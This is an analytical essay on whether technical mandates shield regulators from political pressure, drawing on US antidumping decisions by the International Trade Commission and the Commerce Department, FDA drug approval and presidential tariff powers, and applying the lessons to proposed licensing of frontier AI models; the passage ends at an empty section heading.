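# Whether technical mandates insulate AI licensing and release regulators from political pressure

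## What a technical mandate is and how it is meant to keep politics out

A technical mandate is a legal instruction to decide by stated factual or scientific criteria rather than by general policy preference. Governments give such mandates to the bodies that handle import protection, medicines, nuclear safety, banks and interest rates, usually hoping to give elected officials less say over individual outcomes. The same idea appears in proposals to license advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the evidence on whether technical mandates work comes from older regulators.

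The US International Trade Commission (ITC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both have technical mandates. The ITC decides whether imports have caused "material injury" to a domestic industry. If they have, and the Commerce Department finds that foreign firms are selling below their home price or below cost, the government puts an antidumping duty on the goods. The FDA decides whether a new medicine is safe and effective. The Federal Communications Commission, by contrast, grants broadcast licences in "the public interest", a phrase that can cover almost any consideration, including those a politician would raise.

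The trade standard is fairly loose, since it excludes trivial harm without fixing an amount. Congress defined material injury as harm that is "not inconsequential, immaterial, or unimportant", a definition that the U.S. Court of International Trade quoted in a subsidy case. The commissioners must also find that the imports caused the harm. In an antidumping case, the same court listed what they must examine: the volume of the imports, their effect on US prices for the competing product, and their impact on US producers. The court overturns findings that lack substantial evidence in the record.

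Drug law constrains the FDA further. A company must show that its drug works with "substantial evidence". Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). Without that evidence, the FDA must refuse approval, according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also lists insufficient information about safety as a ground for refusal. Drug law therefore specifies what the agency must decide, what kind of evidence it can rely on, and that the company is refused if the evidence is lacking, all of which a public-interest standard leaves open.

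A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission before training, releasing or operating one. The developer would presumably submit test results showing, for instance, how much the model helps an unskilled person break into a computer network and how well the company guards the model against theft. An official body would compare the results with a standard, then approve, attach conditions, ask for more tests or refuse. It would also need the power to suspend a licence on new evidence, as the FDA can with drugs. Governments can also make release decisions without a licensing law, as the US government did in 2026.

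The wording of a mandate does not determine how secure the people who apply it are in their jobs. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; special rules* for trade cases names two deciding authorities, the Secretary of Commerce and the ITC. The secretary sits in the president's cabinet. The president appoints the ITC's six commissioners, no more than three from one party, to nonrenewable nine-year terms, according to *Undeflected Pressure?* (Aquilante, 2018), a study of the commission's votes. Both authorities apply technical criteria, but only the commissioners have much formal independence, which is protection written in law, such as fixed terms, limits on removal and separate funding. Actual independence, the extent to which a body decides without political direction in practice, may be greater or smaller than the law suggests. Neither careful wording nor a fixed term prevents a bypass, in which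 someone reaches the desired outcome through another official or legal power.

All these arrangements are meant to produce insulation, the degree to which a decision stays the same when political pressure changes and the evidence does not. Political pressure here means any attempt by elected officials, parties or their appointees to change a decision for reasons outside the mandate. A minister who asks the regulator to recheck faulty data is therefore not applying political pressure, though a minister who wants a different answer may well make the same request.

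### Why legislators hand decisions over

Legislators could try to write the right answers into the statute. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), an influential account of how Congress designs agencies, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast regard this as the best solution where it is possible. It fails when the best policy depends on arcane information or when knowledge of the problem keeps changing. This is true of drug safety and even more so of frontier AI, where a list of dangerous capabilities written into law one year could be out of date the next.

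Delegation can also help a promise survive a change of government. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break that promise once firms and workers have set prices and wages based on it. The usual remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation and does not answer to voters. A licensing body might similarly make AI developers more willing to spend on safety testing, if they expected the next administration to apply the same standard. But the need for commitment cannot fully explain delegation. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), point out that budgets and taxes suffer from the same broken promises, yet societies almost never hand them to independent officials.

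A less flattering motive for giving decisions to an agency is to relieve politicians of pressure from lobbyists. In standard models of lobbying, politicians gain from trading favours for support, so they would seem to lose by handing that power to an agency. Under the theory of political pressure deflection, an incumbent moves import protection into an agency so that a challenger cannot offer it to interest groups in return for support, much as an established firm might act to keep competitors out of its market. The main example is US trade policy since 1934, especially antidumping law.

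Deflection may only move the lobbying somewhere less visible. In *When Free Traders Become Protectionists*, Miler and Allee describe members of Congress who vote for free trade and then work for protection on behalf of local industries at the ITC. They regard this as a rational way to please constituents on both sides that depends on the agency's low visibility. If they are right, a technical mandate can be popular with politicians because it still lets them influence the agency.

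### Which tasks suit bureaucrats and which suit politicians

Alesina and Tabellini ask whether citizens who don't yet know their own place in society would choose a politician or a bureaucrat to perform a task. In their model, the outcome *y* is the sum of the policymaker's ability θ, effort *a* and random noise ε, and the public sees only *y*. A politician wants re-election and wins it if the outcome reaches what voters would expect from an average challenger, so doing better than that brings no further reward. A top bureaucrat wants professional peers and future employers to think well of his or her ability, so every improvement in the outcome brings some reward.

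Both types work until the cost of a little more effort equals the reward for it. With the value of office and the market value of talent each set at 1, the bureaucrat's marginal reward is σ<sub>θ</sub>² / (σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²), the share of the unexplained variation in outcomes that comes from ability. The politician's is 1 / √(2π(σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²)), which measures how likely a little more effort is to tip the election. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of effort is *a*²/2, so that effort equals the marginal reward, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of ability is 0.5, the bureaucrat's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. If it is 2, the bureaucrat's effort rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18.

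In this model, bureaucrats therefore suit technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort and nobody knows in advance who has it. They have more to gain than politicians from appearing able, even though they are no more able. Peers can also judge technical performance better than voters can, which strengthens the case for giving these tasks to bureaucrats.

The result depends heavily on who those peers are. Alesina and Tabellini concede that the head of an important agency may be preparing to enter politics and so may care about popularity. They also include private employers among the people a bureaucrat hopes to impress, and treat this as an incentive to do good work. In AI licensing, the most likely private employers would be the licensed companies, which might disagree with the public about what makes a regulator talented.

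The argument is different for redistribution. Suppose a politician must divide a cake among three voters. The politician needs only two votes, so gives two voters half each and the third nothing. The two winners expect the same treatment if they re-elect the incumbent and cannot be sure of it from a challenger, so the incumbent wins more than half the time and has less reason to work hard. Voters would prefer a bureaucrat with instructions to divide the cake fairly, provided that somebody can define "fairly" in advance. Alesina and Tabellini cite an Indian comparison by the economist Stuti Khemani, in which a nonpolitical finance commission distributed money among the states more consistently with equity goals than a planning commission of politicians did. Politicians, however, would never choose to give this power away. The working paper behind the article, also called *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*,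 adds that politicians do better where flexibility is valuable because the public's preferences may shift, and where a decision requires compensating the losers, but worse where small but powerful interests have large stakes.

By these criteria, the case for having an expert body license frontier models is mixed. An expert body suits the work because it is difficult, few people can do it, and a handful of rich companies have a lot at stake in the result. But each decision also gives one firm or country a commercial advantage, and the public's tolerance for the risks could change quickly, which both weigh against delegating the decision.

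Politicians do not necessarily delegate the tasks that citizens would want them to. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) finds that politicians delegate risky tasks so that someone else takes the blame, and keep those that build winning coalitions or attract campaign contributions. It describes trade policy as very politicised and a rich source of contributions. This is hard to reconcile with Congress's decision to give injury findings to the ITC, unless Congress gave away less than it seemed to.

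### The argument that agencies stay responsive by design

McCubbins and colleagues argue that the House, the Senate and the president strike a bargain when they pass a law, and each then worries that the agency will drift from it, perhaps at the urging of one of the others. Drift is hard to correct afterwards. If their three ideal policies are the corners of a triangle, the bargain lies somewhere inside. When the agency moves policy to any other point in the triangle, at least one of the three prefers the new policy and will block a law to restore the bargain. Threats to punish the agency are therefore weak, and the three do better to build control into its procedures at the start.

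Legislators can influence an agency's decisions through rules about evidence. Drug makers must prove a product safe before they sell it, whereas a regulator who wanted to stop the sale of a chemical had, at the time of the article, to prove it dangerous. Where cause and effect are uncertain, the burden of proof alone can decide whether companies or their critics usually win. Compulsory notices, comment periods and hearings slow the agency down, which gives interested groups time to alert politicians, and politicians time to step in before a decision takes effect. The theory calls this alert a "fire alarm". McCubbins and colleagues say the aim is to "stack the deck" for the groups that the original coalition favoured. They also expect agencies to run on a kind of autopilot, with policy following those groups' changing wishes without new legislation.

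This is partly a theory of insulation, though it is usually read as the opposite, a theory of political control. The procedures bind the agency to the politicians who passed the law, which protects it from whoever holds office later, including the same politicians if they change their minds. A technical mandate for AI might protect a regulator quite well from a new president's wishes and still preserve the preferences of the companies or campaigners who influenced Congress when it wrote the mandate.

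The evidence for stacked decks is mixed. Steven Balla, in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), studied public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who stood to lose from the reform than to those who stood to gain, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Balla cautions that Congress may have had influence by other means. Staffing is plausibly one of them. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, compared how different agencies distribute federal money and found that politicising an agency's senior posts affects how responsive it is to politics.

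A lack of visible congressional oversight proves little about whether an agency is independent. Weingast and Moran note in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that people who believe agencies are independent point to Congress's rare oversight hearings and perfunctory attention to appointments and budgets. But Congress would also have no reason to hold hearings if an agency already did what Congress wanted.

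### The channels through which pressure arrives

Political pressure can come before, during or after the technical judgement. It rarely takes the form of an order to decide a case in a certain way.

| Channel | How it can change an outcome |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Politicians choose people who already share their views, and need give no instructions later. |
| Removal | Officials who could lose their posts over an unwelcome decision have a reason to avoid it. |
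| Budget | Legislators cut the body's funds or forbid spending on a particular case. |
| Choice of cases | Someone decides which products, petitions or companies the body examines at all. |
| Choice of method | Officials pick the test, data or comparison that gives the desired result. |
| Timing | A decision comes early, or waits until an election has passed. |
| Control of publication | Superiors withhold, edit or delay findings, so that outsiders cannot check the decision against the evidence. |
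| Bypass | Another official or legal power delivers what the technical body will not or cannot. |

The president and Congress do not share these powers equally. McCubbins and colleagues observe that a president can dismiss the heads of ordinary executive agencies and issue executive orders without the agreement of either chamber, and they expect Congress to build in protections for that reason. How far removal law allows it to do so is a separate question. Congress controls funding, and legislators can add a rider to a spending bill to stop an agency from working on a particular investigation. Because the bill covers so many programmes, few members will vote it down over one rider. The Senate also votes on nominees to the ITC, first in the Finance Committee and then in the full chamber. According to Aquilante, the committee's trade subcommittee authorises the commission's budget and can ask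 it for investigations.

Political influence on the choice of method is harder to spot, because each option may be defensible. Commerce Department officials can calculate the dumping margin in several ways, and an importer who faces a high duty cannot easily tell whether they chose the method for professional or political reasons.

Bypass differs from the other channels because the technical body may do its work perfectly and still not determine the outcome. In *The political economy of administered protection* (1982), Finger, Hall and Nelson distinguished a low, technical track of import protection, governed by rules, from a high track, where decisions take up considerable attention from government officials. An industry that loses on the low track can try the high one. A researcher who looked only at a technical commission's votes would miss this.

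### An illustration with a threshold

A simple model, which does not describe any real agency, illustrates when pressure on the judgement itself can matter. Let *e* be a product's safety score based on the evidence, and *t* the threshold for approval. The body approves the product if *e* is at least *t*. Let *d* be the largest amount by which pressure can shift the officials' judgement without courts, colleagues or the press noticing. Pressure can then change the result only when *e* lies within *d* of *t*.

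Suppose the threshold is 70 and pressure can shift a judgement by 5 points. An AI model that scores 90 gets its licence even if officials mark it down to 85, and one that scores 40 fails even if they mark it up to 45. But pressure can change the outcome near the threshold, by raising a 67 to 72 or lowering a 72 to 67. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, about one case in ten is open to pressure. Scores may well cluster near the threshold, though, since developers who know it have little reason to spend money on going far beyond it. If half of all applicants score between 65 and 75, half the cases are open to pressure under the same mandate.

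Uncertain measurement widens the range of scores that officials can decide either way. If the tests have a margin of error of 10 points either way, officials can treat a score of 58 as 68 without saying anything false, add their 5 points and approve it at 73. The contestable range then runs from 55 to 85, which covers three in ten cases if scores are evenly spread. Aquilante's findings on the ITC fit this pattern, since party pressure seemed to have more effect where the case was less clear-cut. The margin could be large for AI, because a model may have a dangerous ability that a test fails to bring out.

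A burden of proof can narrow the band again. If the law allows approval only when the bottom of the range reaches 70, a product needs a measured score of 80, and pressure of 5 points matters only between 75 and 85. Drug law does roughly this when it treats missing information as a reason to refuse approval. The rule works as long as everyone accepts the 10-point margin. If they don't, people will argue about the size of the margin instead, and the choice of method becomes the place to look for political pressure.

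Tests cannot settle how much risk to accept, and a legislature can properly lower the threshold *t* from 70 to 60 if it does so openly. Alesina and Tabellini give a British example in which politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it. But if the statute leaves *t* vague, as "material injury" arguably does, officials can move the threshold while appearing only to measure.

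### What would count as evidence of a political cycle

One way to detect pressure that nobody admits to is to look for a political cycle, a regular change in decisions that follows elections, terms of office or changes of party control. The change should recur over several elections and remain after the researcher allows for the strength of each case. It should also be largest where politicians have most to gain, for example in industries that employ many people in an important senator's state. Under the threshold model, strong and hopeless cases should come out the same way whoever is in power, and only the close ones should change.

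Economic conditions can create a false appearance of an election cycle. Bown (2008) matched antidumping cases in nine developing countries with production data for 28 industries, and found that the industries that sought and received protection were responding to macroeconomic shocks. If a recession falls in an election year, more firms will suffer real injury, and a commission that faithfully follows its mandate will grant more duties. Since national elections are few, one or two such coincidences can create a convincing pattern. Aquilante's data contain 2,608 votes by individual commissioners between 1989 and 2010, but the period includes only five presidential elections, which limits what the data can show about election timing.

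Changes in the cases filed cause a subtler problem, because companies decide when to ask for help. Hillberry and McCalman studied the decision to file by using monthly US import figures to trace what happened in the two years before industries filed antidumping petitions. In a hypothetical example, a commission receives 100 petitions in an ordinary year and grants 60. In a recession it receives 50 more, all with real injury, and grants every one. The approval rate rises from 60 to 73 per cent though the commission has not changed its standard. If instead a friendlier commission takes office, 50 industries with weak cases might file in addition to the usual 100. If the commission approves 30 of the weak cases, the rate is still 60 per cent, and a researcher who looks only at the rate will miss the change.

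Politicians can also choose when to bring cases. *Elections and The Timing of Trade Disputes* (Pervez, 2014) examined complaints to the World Trade Organization against other countries' antidumping duties. On average, almost six years passed between the duty and the complaint, although governments should want to complain quickly because their exporters are losing money. Pervez argues that governments wait until an election approaches. This could create a political cycle in the cases brought even if the panels hearing them were entirely immune to pressure.

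The absence of an electoral cycle in an agency's decisions is weak evidence of insulation. If an agency favours the same well-connected industries whichever party governs, its decisions will not change around elections. The autopilot that McCubbins and colleagues describe would produce the same pattern. To detect constant pressure, a researcher has to compare cases of similar strength but different political weight, usually by examining the votes of the agency's individual members rather than its totals.

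## How elections and parties affect antidumping decisions

The ITC usually publishes how each commissioner voted, so researchers can compare commissioners who judged the same evidence under the same law. These comparisons show that a commissioner's party affects some antidumping votes. The evidence that presidential elections also affect votes is weaker. Politicians can influence antidumping decisions more easily through the Commerce Department, which calculates the duties, and a president who can raise tariffs under other laws may not need either body.

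### From petition to duty

Aquilante divides the antidumping process into five stages. A case begins when firms, trade associations or unions file a petition with both agencies, alleging that underpriced imports have injured their industry. The petition must name every producer in the industry and include three years of production and sales figures, along with evidence of the price the foreign company charges in its home market.

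| Stage | Deadline | Decision | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 20 days | Commerce decides whether to investigate. | How much evidence is enough |
| Preliminary injury | 45 days | The ITC looks for signs of material injury. | A low standard, which 85 per cent of cases passed in 1989–2010 |
| Preliminary dumping | 160 days after filing | Commerce estimates the dumping margin. | Which prices, costs and comparison countries to use |
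| Final dumping | 235 days after filing | Commerce sets the margin. | The same choices again |
| Final injury | 280 days after filing | The ITC votes on material injury. | How much harm is "material" and whether imports caused it; 65 per cent of cases passed |

A negative decision ends the case at every stage except the preliminary dumping decision. Of the 771 petitions that US industries filed between 1989 and 2010, 538 reached a final injury vote. If the ITC votes yes, importers pay a duty equal to the dumping margin Commerce calculated. The agencies review the duty after five years and usually extend it, and duties last 12 years on average (Bown, Erbahar and colleagues 2025, *Trade Protection Along Supply Chains*). Petitions are hard enough to prepare that experience helps. Steel producers filed 64 between 1980 and 1987, while more than half of manufacturing industries filed none.

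Commerce has the most discretion when it calculates the margin. For a company in a market economy, officials compare the US price with the company's own home price or costs. The US classes China as a non-market economy, so officials can use prices and costs from a surrogate country, such as India or Brazil, for Chinese goods. If a Chinese tyre sold for $50 in the US and Indian prices implied a fair value of $60, the margin would be 20 per cent of the US price. It would rise to 60 per cent if officials used Brazilian prices that implied a fair value of $80.

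*Politically Motivated Trade Protection* (Bown, Erbahar and colleagues, 2024) reports that US antidumping duties on Chinese goods averaged 160 per cent between 1989 and 2020, against 48 per cent for other countries. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in pricing. In the same period, the Commerce Department found dumping in 99 per cent of the Chinese cases, while the International Trade Commission found injury in 77 per cent. Because Commerce rejected almost no Chinese cases, any political influence on its work would show up mainly in the size of the duty.

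Congress moved dumping investigations from the Treasury to Commerce in 1980 because Commerce seemed more inclined to protect US firms and workers. The White House can also intervene directly, since the president chooses the department's senior officials. In 2017, Commerce reversed a negative position in one case after Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, sent a letter recommending action. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the reversal, but no fixed terms or party-balance rule protected Commerce's senior officials from White House pressure.

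Donations may also affect duties. Evans and Sherlund, in *Are Antidumping Duties for Sale?*, matched cases from 1981 to 1995 with contributions from the petitioners' political action committees, through which US firms and unions give money to candidates. Duties tended to be higher for politically active petitioners. Firms with a lot at stake might both donate more and prepare better cases, so Evans and Sherlund used industry features, such as concentration and workforce size, to predict which petitioners would donate. Those features could affect duties in other ways, so there is still some doubt about whether donations caused the higher duties.

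### Six seats and a party balance

The ITC has much more formal independence. A new commissioner's term starts every 18 months, so a president would normally fill two or three of the six seats in four years. The president picks the chairman for a two-year term, and consecutive chairmen must come from different parties, according to the commission's *Commissioners* page.

Vacancies can undo much of this. The intellectual property news site ip fray (2026) reported that half the ITC's seats had been empty since 1 February 2025. By June 2026, the three remaining commissioners were all serving past the end of their terms. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in its briefing *President Trump Nominates Five Commissioners to Restore the U.S. International Trade Commission* (2026) that three commissioners were arguably the minimum for a quorum, in which case a single recusal could stop the ITC from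 acting.

In July the Senate confirmed five new commissioners, giving the ITC its first full panel since 2022, according to ip fray's *ITC returns to 100% manpower for first time in four years* (2026). The commission again has three Democrats and three Republicans, but President Trump nominated all six, including the Democrat Jason Kearns, whom Barack Obama had originally nominated. Staggered terms are supposed to prevent one president from choosing a whole commission, but they can't do so if seats stay empty for years and one president then fills them together. How much a fixed term protects a commissioner also depends on the law on removing commissioners, which was the subject of a major ruling in 2026.

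### Swing states and presidents' first terms

Because presidents win elections state by state, they have the most to gain from helping industries in swing states. In the 2024 version of their study, Bown and colleagues tested whether antidumping duties on Chinese goods favored these industries between 1989 and 2020. They counted a state as swing if the two parties finished within five percentage points of each other in midterm elections to the House of Representatives. Presidential results would have been a riskier measure because the duties might have influenced them.

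The study measured each industry's share of employment in swing states, giving more weight to states with more electoral votes. It used employment figures from 1988, which predate all the duties it studied. Because the list of swing states changes from term to term, the study could compare the same industry when it was politically valuable and when it was not.

In presidents' first terms, an increase of one standard deviation in an industry's swing-state importance raised the share of its products under antidumping duties by 0.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the average share of 2.1 per cent. In second terms, when the president could not run again, swing-state importance had no detectable effect. This makes it less likely that the government was simply favouring large industries, since such favouritism should not end with re-election. However, the comparison covers only five first terms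 and three second terms.

Bown and colleagues also studied 534 votes by individual commissioners in cases against China during presidents' first terms. They compared votes by the same commissioner on the same industry at different times. An increase of one standard deviation in the industry's swing-state importance raised the chance of a vote for the petitioner by 12 percentage points. The average chance was 79 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 2 to 22 points.

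Some of the study's own checks give reason for caution. Bown and colleagues randomly reassigned swing status among states, running 1,000 trials with each of two methods. If the ordinary significance test were accurate, about 3 per cent of trials would have shown a significant positive effect on duties. The actual figures were 17 per cent with one method and 19 per cent with the other, so the test was probably too lenient. When they compared each president's first term with the term or terms before it, the effect remained but was only a third to a half as large.

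The October 2025 version deals with part of this problem. Bown and colleagues now identify swing states with a model by the economist David Strömberg, which estimates each state's chance of deciding the presidential election. They also include duties against foreign subsidies and safeguards, which are temporary limits on imports from nearly all countries. Their main measure multiplies an industry's swing-state importance by the number of antidumping petitions it filed from 1980 to 1987, on the theory that political importance helps an industry most when it knows how to ask for protection.

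In the new version, the effect again appears in first terms but not second terms. Randomly reassigning the swing states now gives an average effect close to zero, about three standard deviations below the real estimate. The effect on measures against all countries is less than half the effect on measures against China alone. Surrogate prices could explain this difference if they give officials more room to respond to politics, but so could voters' particular concern about China. The new version leaves out the commissioners' votes, so the 12-point figure comes from the 2024 draft.

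Neither version establishes how a president's electoral needs affect the final decision. Commerce found dumping in nearly every case, so its findings can hardly explain why some Chinese goods face a duty and others don't. The influence could run through the ITC's votes or through petitions. Industries in swing states may file more often during a first term because they expect a sympathetic hearing. Duties would then follow a political cycle even if the commissioners never changed their standard. Bown and colleagues estimate that this protection eliminated a net 177,000 manufacturing jobs between 1993 and 2016, mostly because it raised costs for firms that buy protected goods such as steel.

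Within presidents' first terms, duties did not become more responsive to swing states as the election approached. In the 2024 version, Bown and colleagues attribute this to the procedure, because a president may influence the agencies' decisions but cannot control when they make them. Presidents do control when to open a dispute against another country at the World Trade Organization. *Suspiciously Timed Trade Disputes*, a 2017 study by Paola Conconi and others, found that presidents are more likely to open disputes in the year before they seek re-election, as Aquilante notes. The disputes also tend to involve industries that are important in swing states. Statutory deadlines may therefore protect the timing of a decision from political pressure quite well, even if they do little to protect its content.

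### Party, senators and the individual commissioner

Aquilante's study of 2,608 final injury votes offers better evidence about the commissioners themselves, because it compares commissioners who voted on the same case, with the same record and under the same economic conditions. Democratic commissioners were still about 13 percentage points more likely than Republicans to vote for the petitioner. Democrats in Congress were also more protectionist than Republicans over the same decades.

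This gap could arise without any political pressure on commissioners after their appointment. A Democratic commissioner may sincerely believe that a smaller loss of sales counts as material injury, and the statute is loose enough to allow that reading. Only 19 people served on the ITC during the period, so a few individuals could have influenced the result. However, the gap remained statistically significant when Aquilante allowed for similarity among each commissioner's votes. The appointing president's party mattered less than the commissioner's own. Commissioners appointed by Democratic presidents were, if anything, slightly less favourable to petitioners than others of the same party and background.

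The limit of three seats per party should stop this gap from turning into a political cycle, because a new president who replaces a Republican commissioner with another Republican leaves the balance unchanged. But the limit does not guarantee balance when seats are empty. In June 2026, Democrats held two of the three occupied seats.

Aquilante also tested whether senators influence commissioners already in office, focusing on the Senate Finance Committee's trade subcommittee. In one version of the test, a senator had a stake in a case if the petitioning industry was among the ten largest employers in the senator's state. Each additional Democratic senator with a stake widened the gap between Democratic and Republican commissioners by about 4 points, and each additional Republican senator with a stake narrowed it by about 3. The effect disappeared when Aquilante counted the whole Senate instead,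 so the senators who deal with the ITC regularly seem to matter more than general opinion in the party.

Aquilante's test detects only differences between commissioners within a case. If senators persuaded all six commissioners to be more generous to the steel industry, for instance, the gap between the parties would stay the same and the test would not detect the senators' influence.

Aquilante's evidence that pressure matters more in close cases is that the party gap rose from 8 to 21 points when unanimous cases were dropped, in the version of the analysis that separates out the senators' influence. Much of this rise is arithmetic, because commissioners from both parties vote alike in every unanimous case, so dropping those cases necessarily widens the average gap. They accounted for about 55 per cent of the votes, and by a rough calculation, dropping them would raise the gap from 8 points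 to 18 without any change in behaviour. The result confirms that disagreements tend to follow party lines, but it is weak evidence that politicians push harder, or more successfully, when a case is close.

Commissioners serve nine-year terms that cannot be renewed, but they may still care what senators want because many will want another job afterwards. Aquilante mentions one who joined the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body and another who went to the Cato Institute, a think tank often associated with Republicans. Commissioners may also return favours or hope to receive them later. Aquilante had too little information about later careers to test these explanations.

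Earlier studies found congressional influence but did not separate it by party. According to Aquilante, Michael Moore's *Rules or Politics?* (1992) showed that the ITC was more likely to favour petitions involving the constituents of trade subcommittee members. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa's *The Economics and Politics of Trade Policy* (1997) found that commissioners considered economic conditions but also responded to domestic politics.

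### How much a change in votes matters

US law treats a tie among the six commissioners as a vote for the petitioner, which makes protection more likely than a single commissioner's vote would suggest. Suppose that each commissioner votes yes with a probability of 0.50, independently of the others. At least three will vote yes, and the industry will get its duty, in about 66 per cent of cases. If the probability rises by 12 points to 0.62, the industry's chance of winning rises by 19 points to about 85 per cent.

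Real commissioners do not vote independently, because they read the same evidence and discuss the case together. In the China cases, each vote had a 79 per cent chance of favouring the petitioner. If the votes had been independent, petitioners would have won 98 per cent of the time, but the ITC ruled for them in only 77 per cent of cases. If all six commissioners always voted the same way, a 12-point change in each one's chance of voting for the petitioner would change the petitioner's chance of winning by 12 points. The example therefore only illustrates how large the effect could be.

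Vacancies can also change results even if the politics stay the same. A tie on the full six-member commission counts in the petitioner's favour, but three commissioners can't tie, so the petitioner needs two votes. If each commissioner independently has a 0.50 probability of voting for the industry, its chance of winning is 50 per cent with three commissioners, compared with 66 per cent with six. A president or Senate that leaves seats empty could make protection harder to obtain, perhaps without intending to.

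### Evidence that the ITC follows its rules

Several scholars have concluded that the ITC does what its mandate requires. Aquilante cites Baldwin's *The Political Economy of US Import Policy* (1985), Destler's *American Trade Politics* (1986) and Anderson's *Agency Discretion or Statutory Direction* (1993). Deanna Okun, a commissioner from 2000 to 2012, also denied that the role was political.

These conclusions conflict with the later findings less than they seem to. All three works came out before most of the votes that Aquilante studied, and the ITC may have changed. More importantly, a commission can follow its rules in most cases and still respond to politics in some. Evans and Sherlund, summarizing the research, likewise report that import volumes, lost profits and political pressure all influence injury decisions. Aquilante's figures are also consistent with frequent rule-following,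 since more than half of the votes came in cases where Democrats and Republicans all agreed. But that agreement does not prove that commissioners were following the evidence, because senators from both parties might want the same duty.

Apparent political cycles may also reflect the economy's effect on filings. *Can Macroeconomic Factors Predict Antidumping Filings in the United States?* (Ahmad, Gamache and Thomsen, 2018) cites a study by Michael Knetter and Thomas Prusa of filings in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the US from 1980 to 1998. In that study, a fall of one standard deviation in economic growth increased filings by 23 per cent, and a comparable rise in the currency's real value increased them by 33 per cent. A strong dollar makes imports cheaper, which hurts domestic producers and makes the harm easier to prove.

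The link with growth looks weaker in more recent US data. Ahmad and colleagues, who worked for the ITC, tried to predict quarterly filings from 1993 to 2017 using output, employment, trade and exchange rates, but only exchange rates helped much. The researchers suggest that a recession may both encourage and discourage filings, since injury becomes easier to show but firms have less money for lawyers.

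The strength of the dollar is a bigger problem for simple counts of duties than for the studies above. Bown and colleagues control for changes that affect all industries in a presidential term, but this may not fully remove the dollar's effect, since a strong dollar may hurt steel makers more than printers. Aquilante's comparison avoids the problem, because a strong dollar cannot explain why two commissioners disagreed about the same imports. The evidence is therefore firmer for a party effect than for an election effect.

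### How presidents bypass the ITC

Finger, Hall and Nelson place antidumping on the low track, which follows technical rules, rather than the high track, where senior politicians can weigh a complaint against prices, diplomacy and votes. The separation was never complete, and according to Aquilante, Finger and colleagues themselves argued that the ITC's injury decisions involved some discretion.

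In safeguard cases, the ITC investigates whether imports are seriously disrupting an industry and recommends a remedy, but the president decides whether to impose it. The US imposed only eight global safeguards between 1989 and 2020, though each covered many more countries than an antidumping duty. George W. Bush used both safeguards and antidumping duties to protect steel in his first term, and press reports at the time linked this to votes in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

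Other laws allow a president to raise tariffs without a finding of injury from the ITC. In April 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose a 10 per cent tariff on all imports and higher rates on 60 countries (News India Times, *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners*, 2026). He could not have done this under antidumping law, which applies product by product and requires evidence about each one. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Covington, 2026). The ruling did not affect tariffs under other laws, including those on steel and aluminium (Cozen O'Connor, *Supreme Court Rules President Lacks IEEPA Tariff Authority*).

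The same evening, Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allowed a 10 per cent tariff for 150 days, from 24 February to 24 July, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) explained. The Court of International Trade held this tariff unlawful in May, according to Freeman Law's *Life After IEEPA*. When it expired, tariffs of between 10 and 12.5 per cent on 60 economies were ready to replace it under Section 301 of the same act, following an investigation into forced labour.

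On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative, whose office is part of the Executive Office of the President, proposed further Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies. The tariffs ranged from 15 to 35 per cent and could cover about three-fifths of US imports, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). This time the office justified them by saying that foreign governments had encouraged factories to produce more than the market would support.

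Section 301 has its own mandate, which requires the Trade Representative to find that a foreign practice is unreasonable and burdens US commerce, then invite comments and hold a hearing. But the same office opened the investigations of 16 economies in March, made the findings and proposed the remedy. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that 14 of the 16 received an adverse finding, while Mexico and Norway had not yet received a decision.

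The proposed rates suggest that the investigations' findings had little influence on the outcome. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares them with the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. Six of the 14 rates are identical, including those for China, the European Union and Japan, and another four differ by one percentage point. Fourteen separate studies of factory capacity would be very unlikely to arrive independently at rates so close to the old ones. The administration set many of the new rates to match trade deals it had already made, which may explain the similarity. Even then, the rates would come from negotiation, and the investigations would supply a legal basis afterwards. The tariffs would also cover nearly all goods from each economy, although the investigations examined only certain manufacturing sectors.

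These tariffs do not fit the simple theory that presidents raise protection to win votes. The November announcement came three weeks after midterm elections in which Democrats campaigned partly on the cost of tariffs and won control of both chambers of Congress. It also came in Trump's second term, when the research on swing states would predict no electoral effect. But that research concerns which industries obtain trade remedies, so it cannot predict how much protection a president will seek by other means.

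The emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down had taken effect without any investigation, whereas the Section 122 tariff could last only 150 days and the Section 301 tariffs needed months of procedure. Hearings on the November proposals will not begin until 25 January 2027, almost a year after the Court's ruling. The delay gives opponents time to organise and courts a record to examine. But Justice Kavanaugh noted in dissent that other statutes might justify most of the tariffs the majority had struck down. Congress could narrow those statutes, though Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. An AI licensing law that left similar powers in place could be bypassed in the same way, however well it protected licensing officials.

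## How accounting and technology standards bodies respond to political pressure

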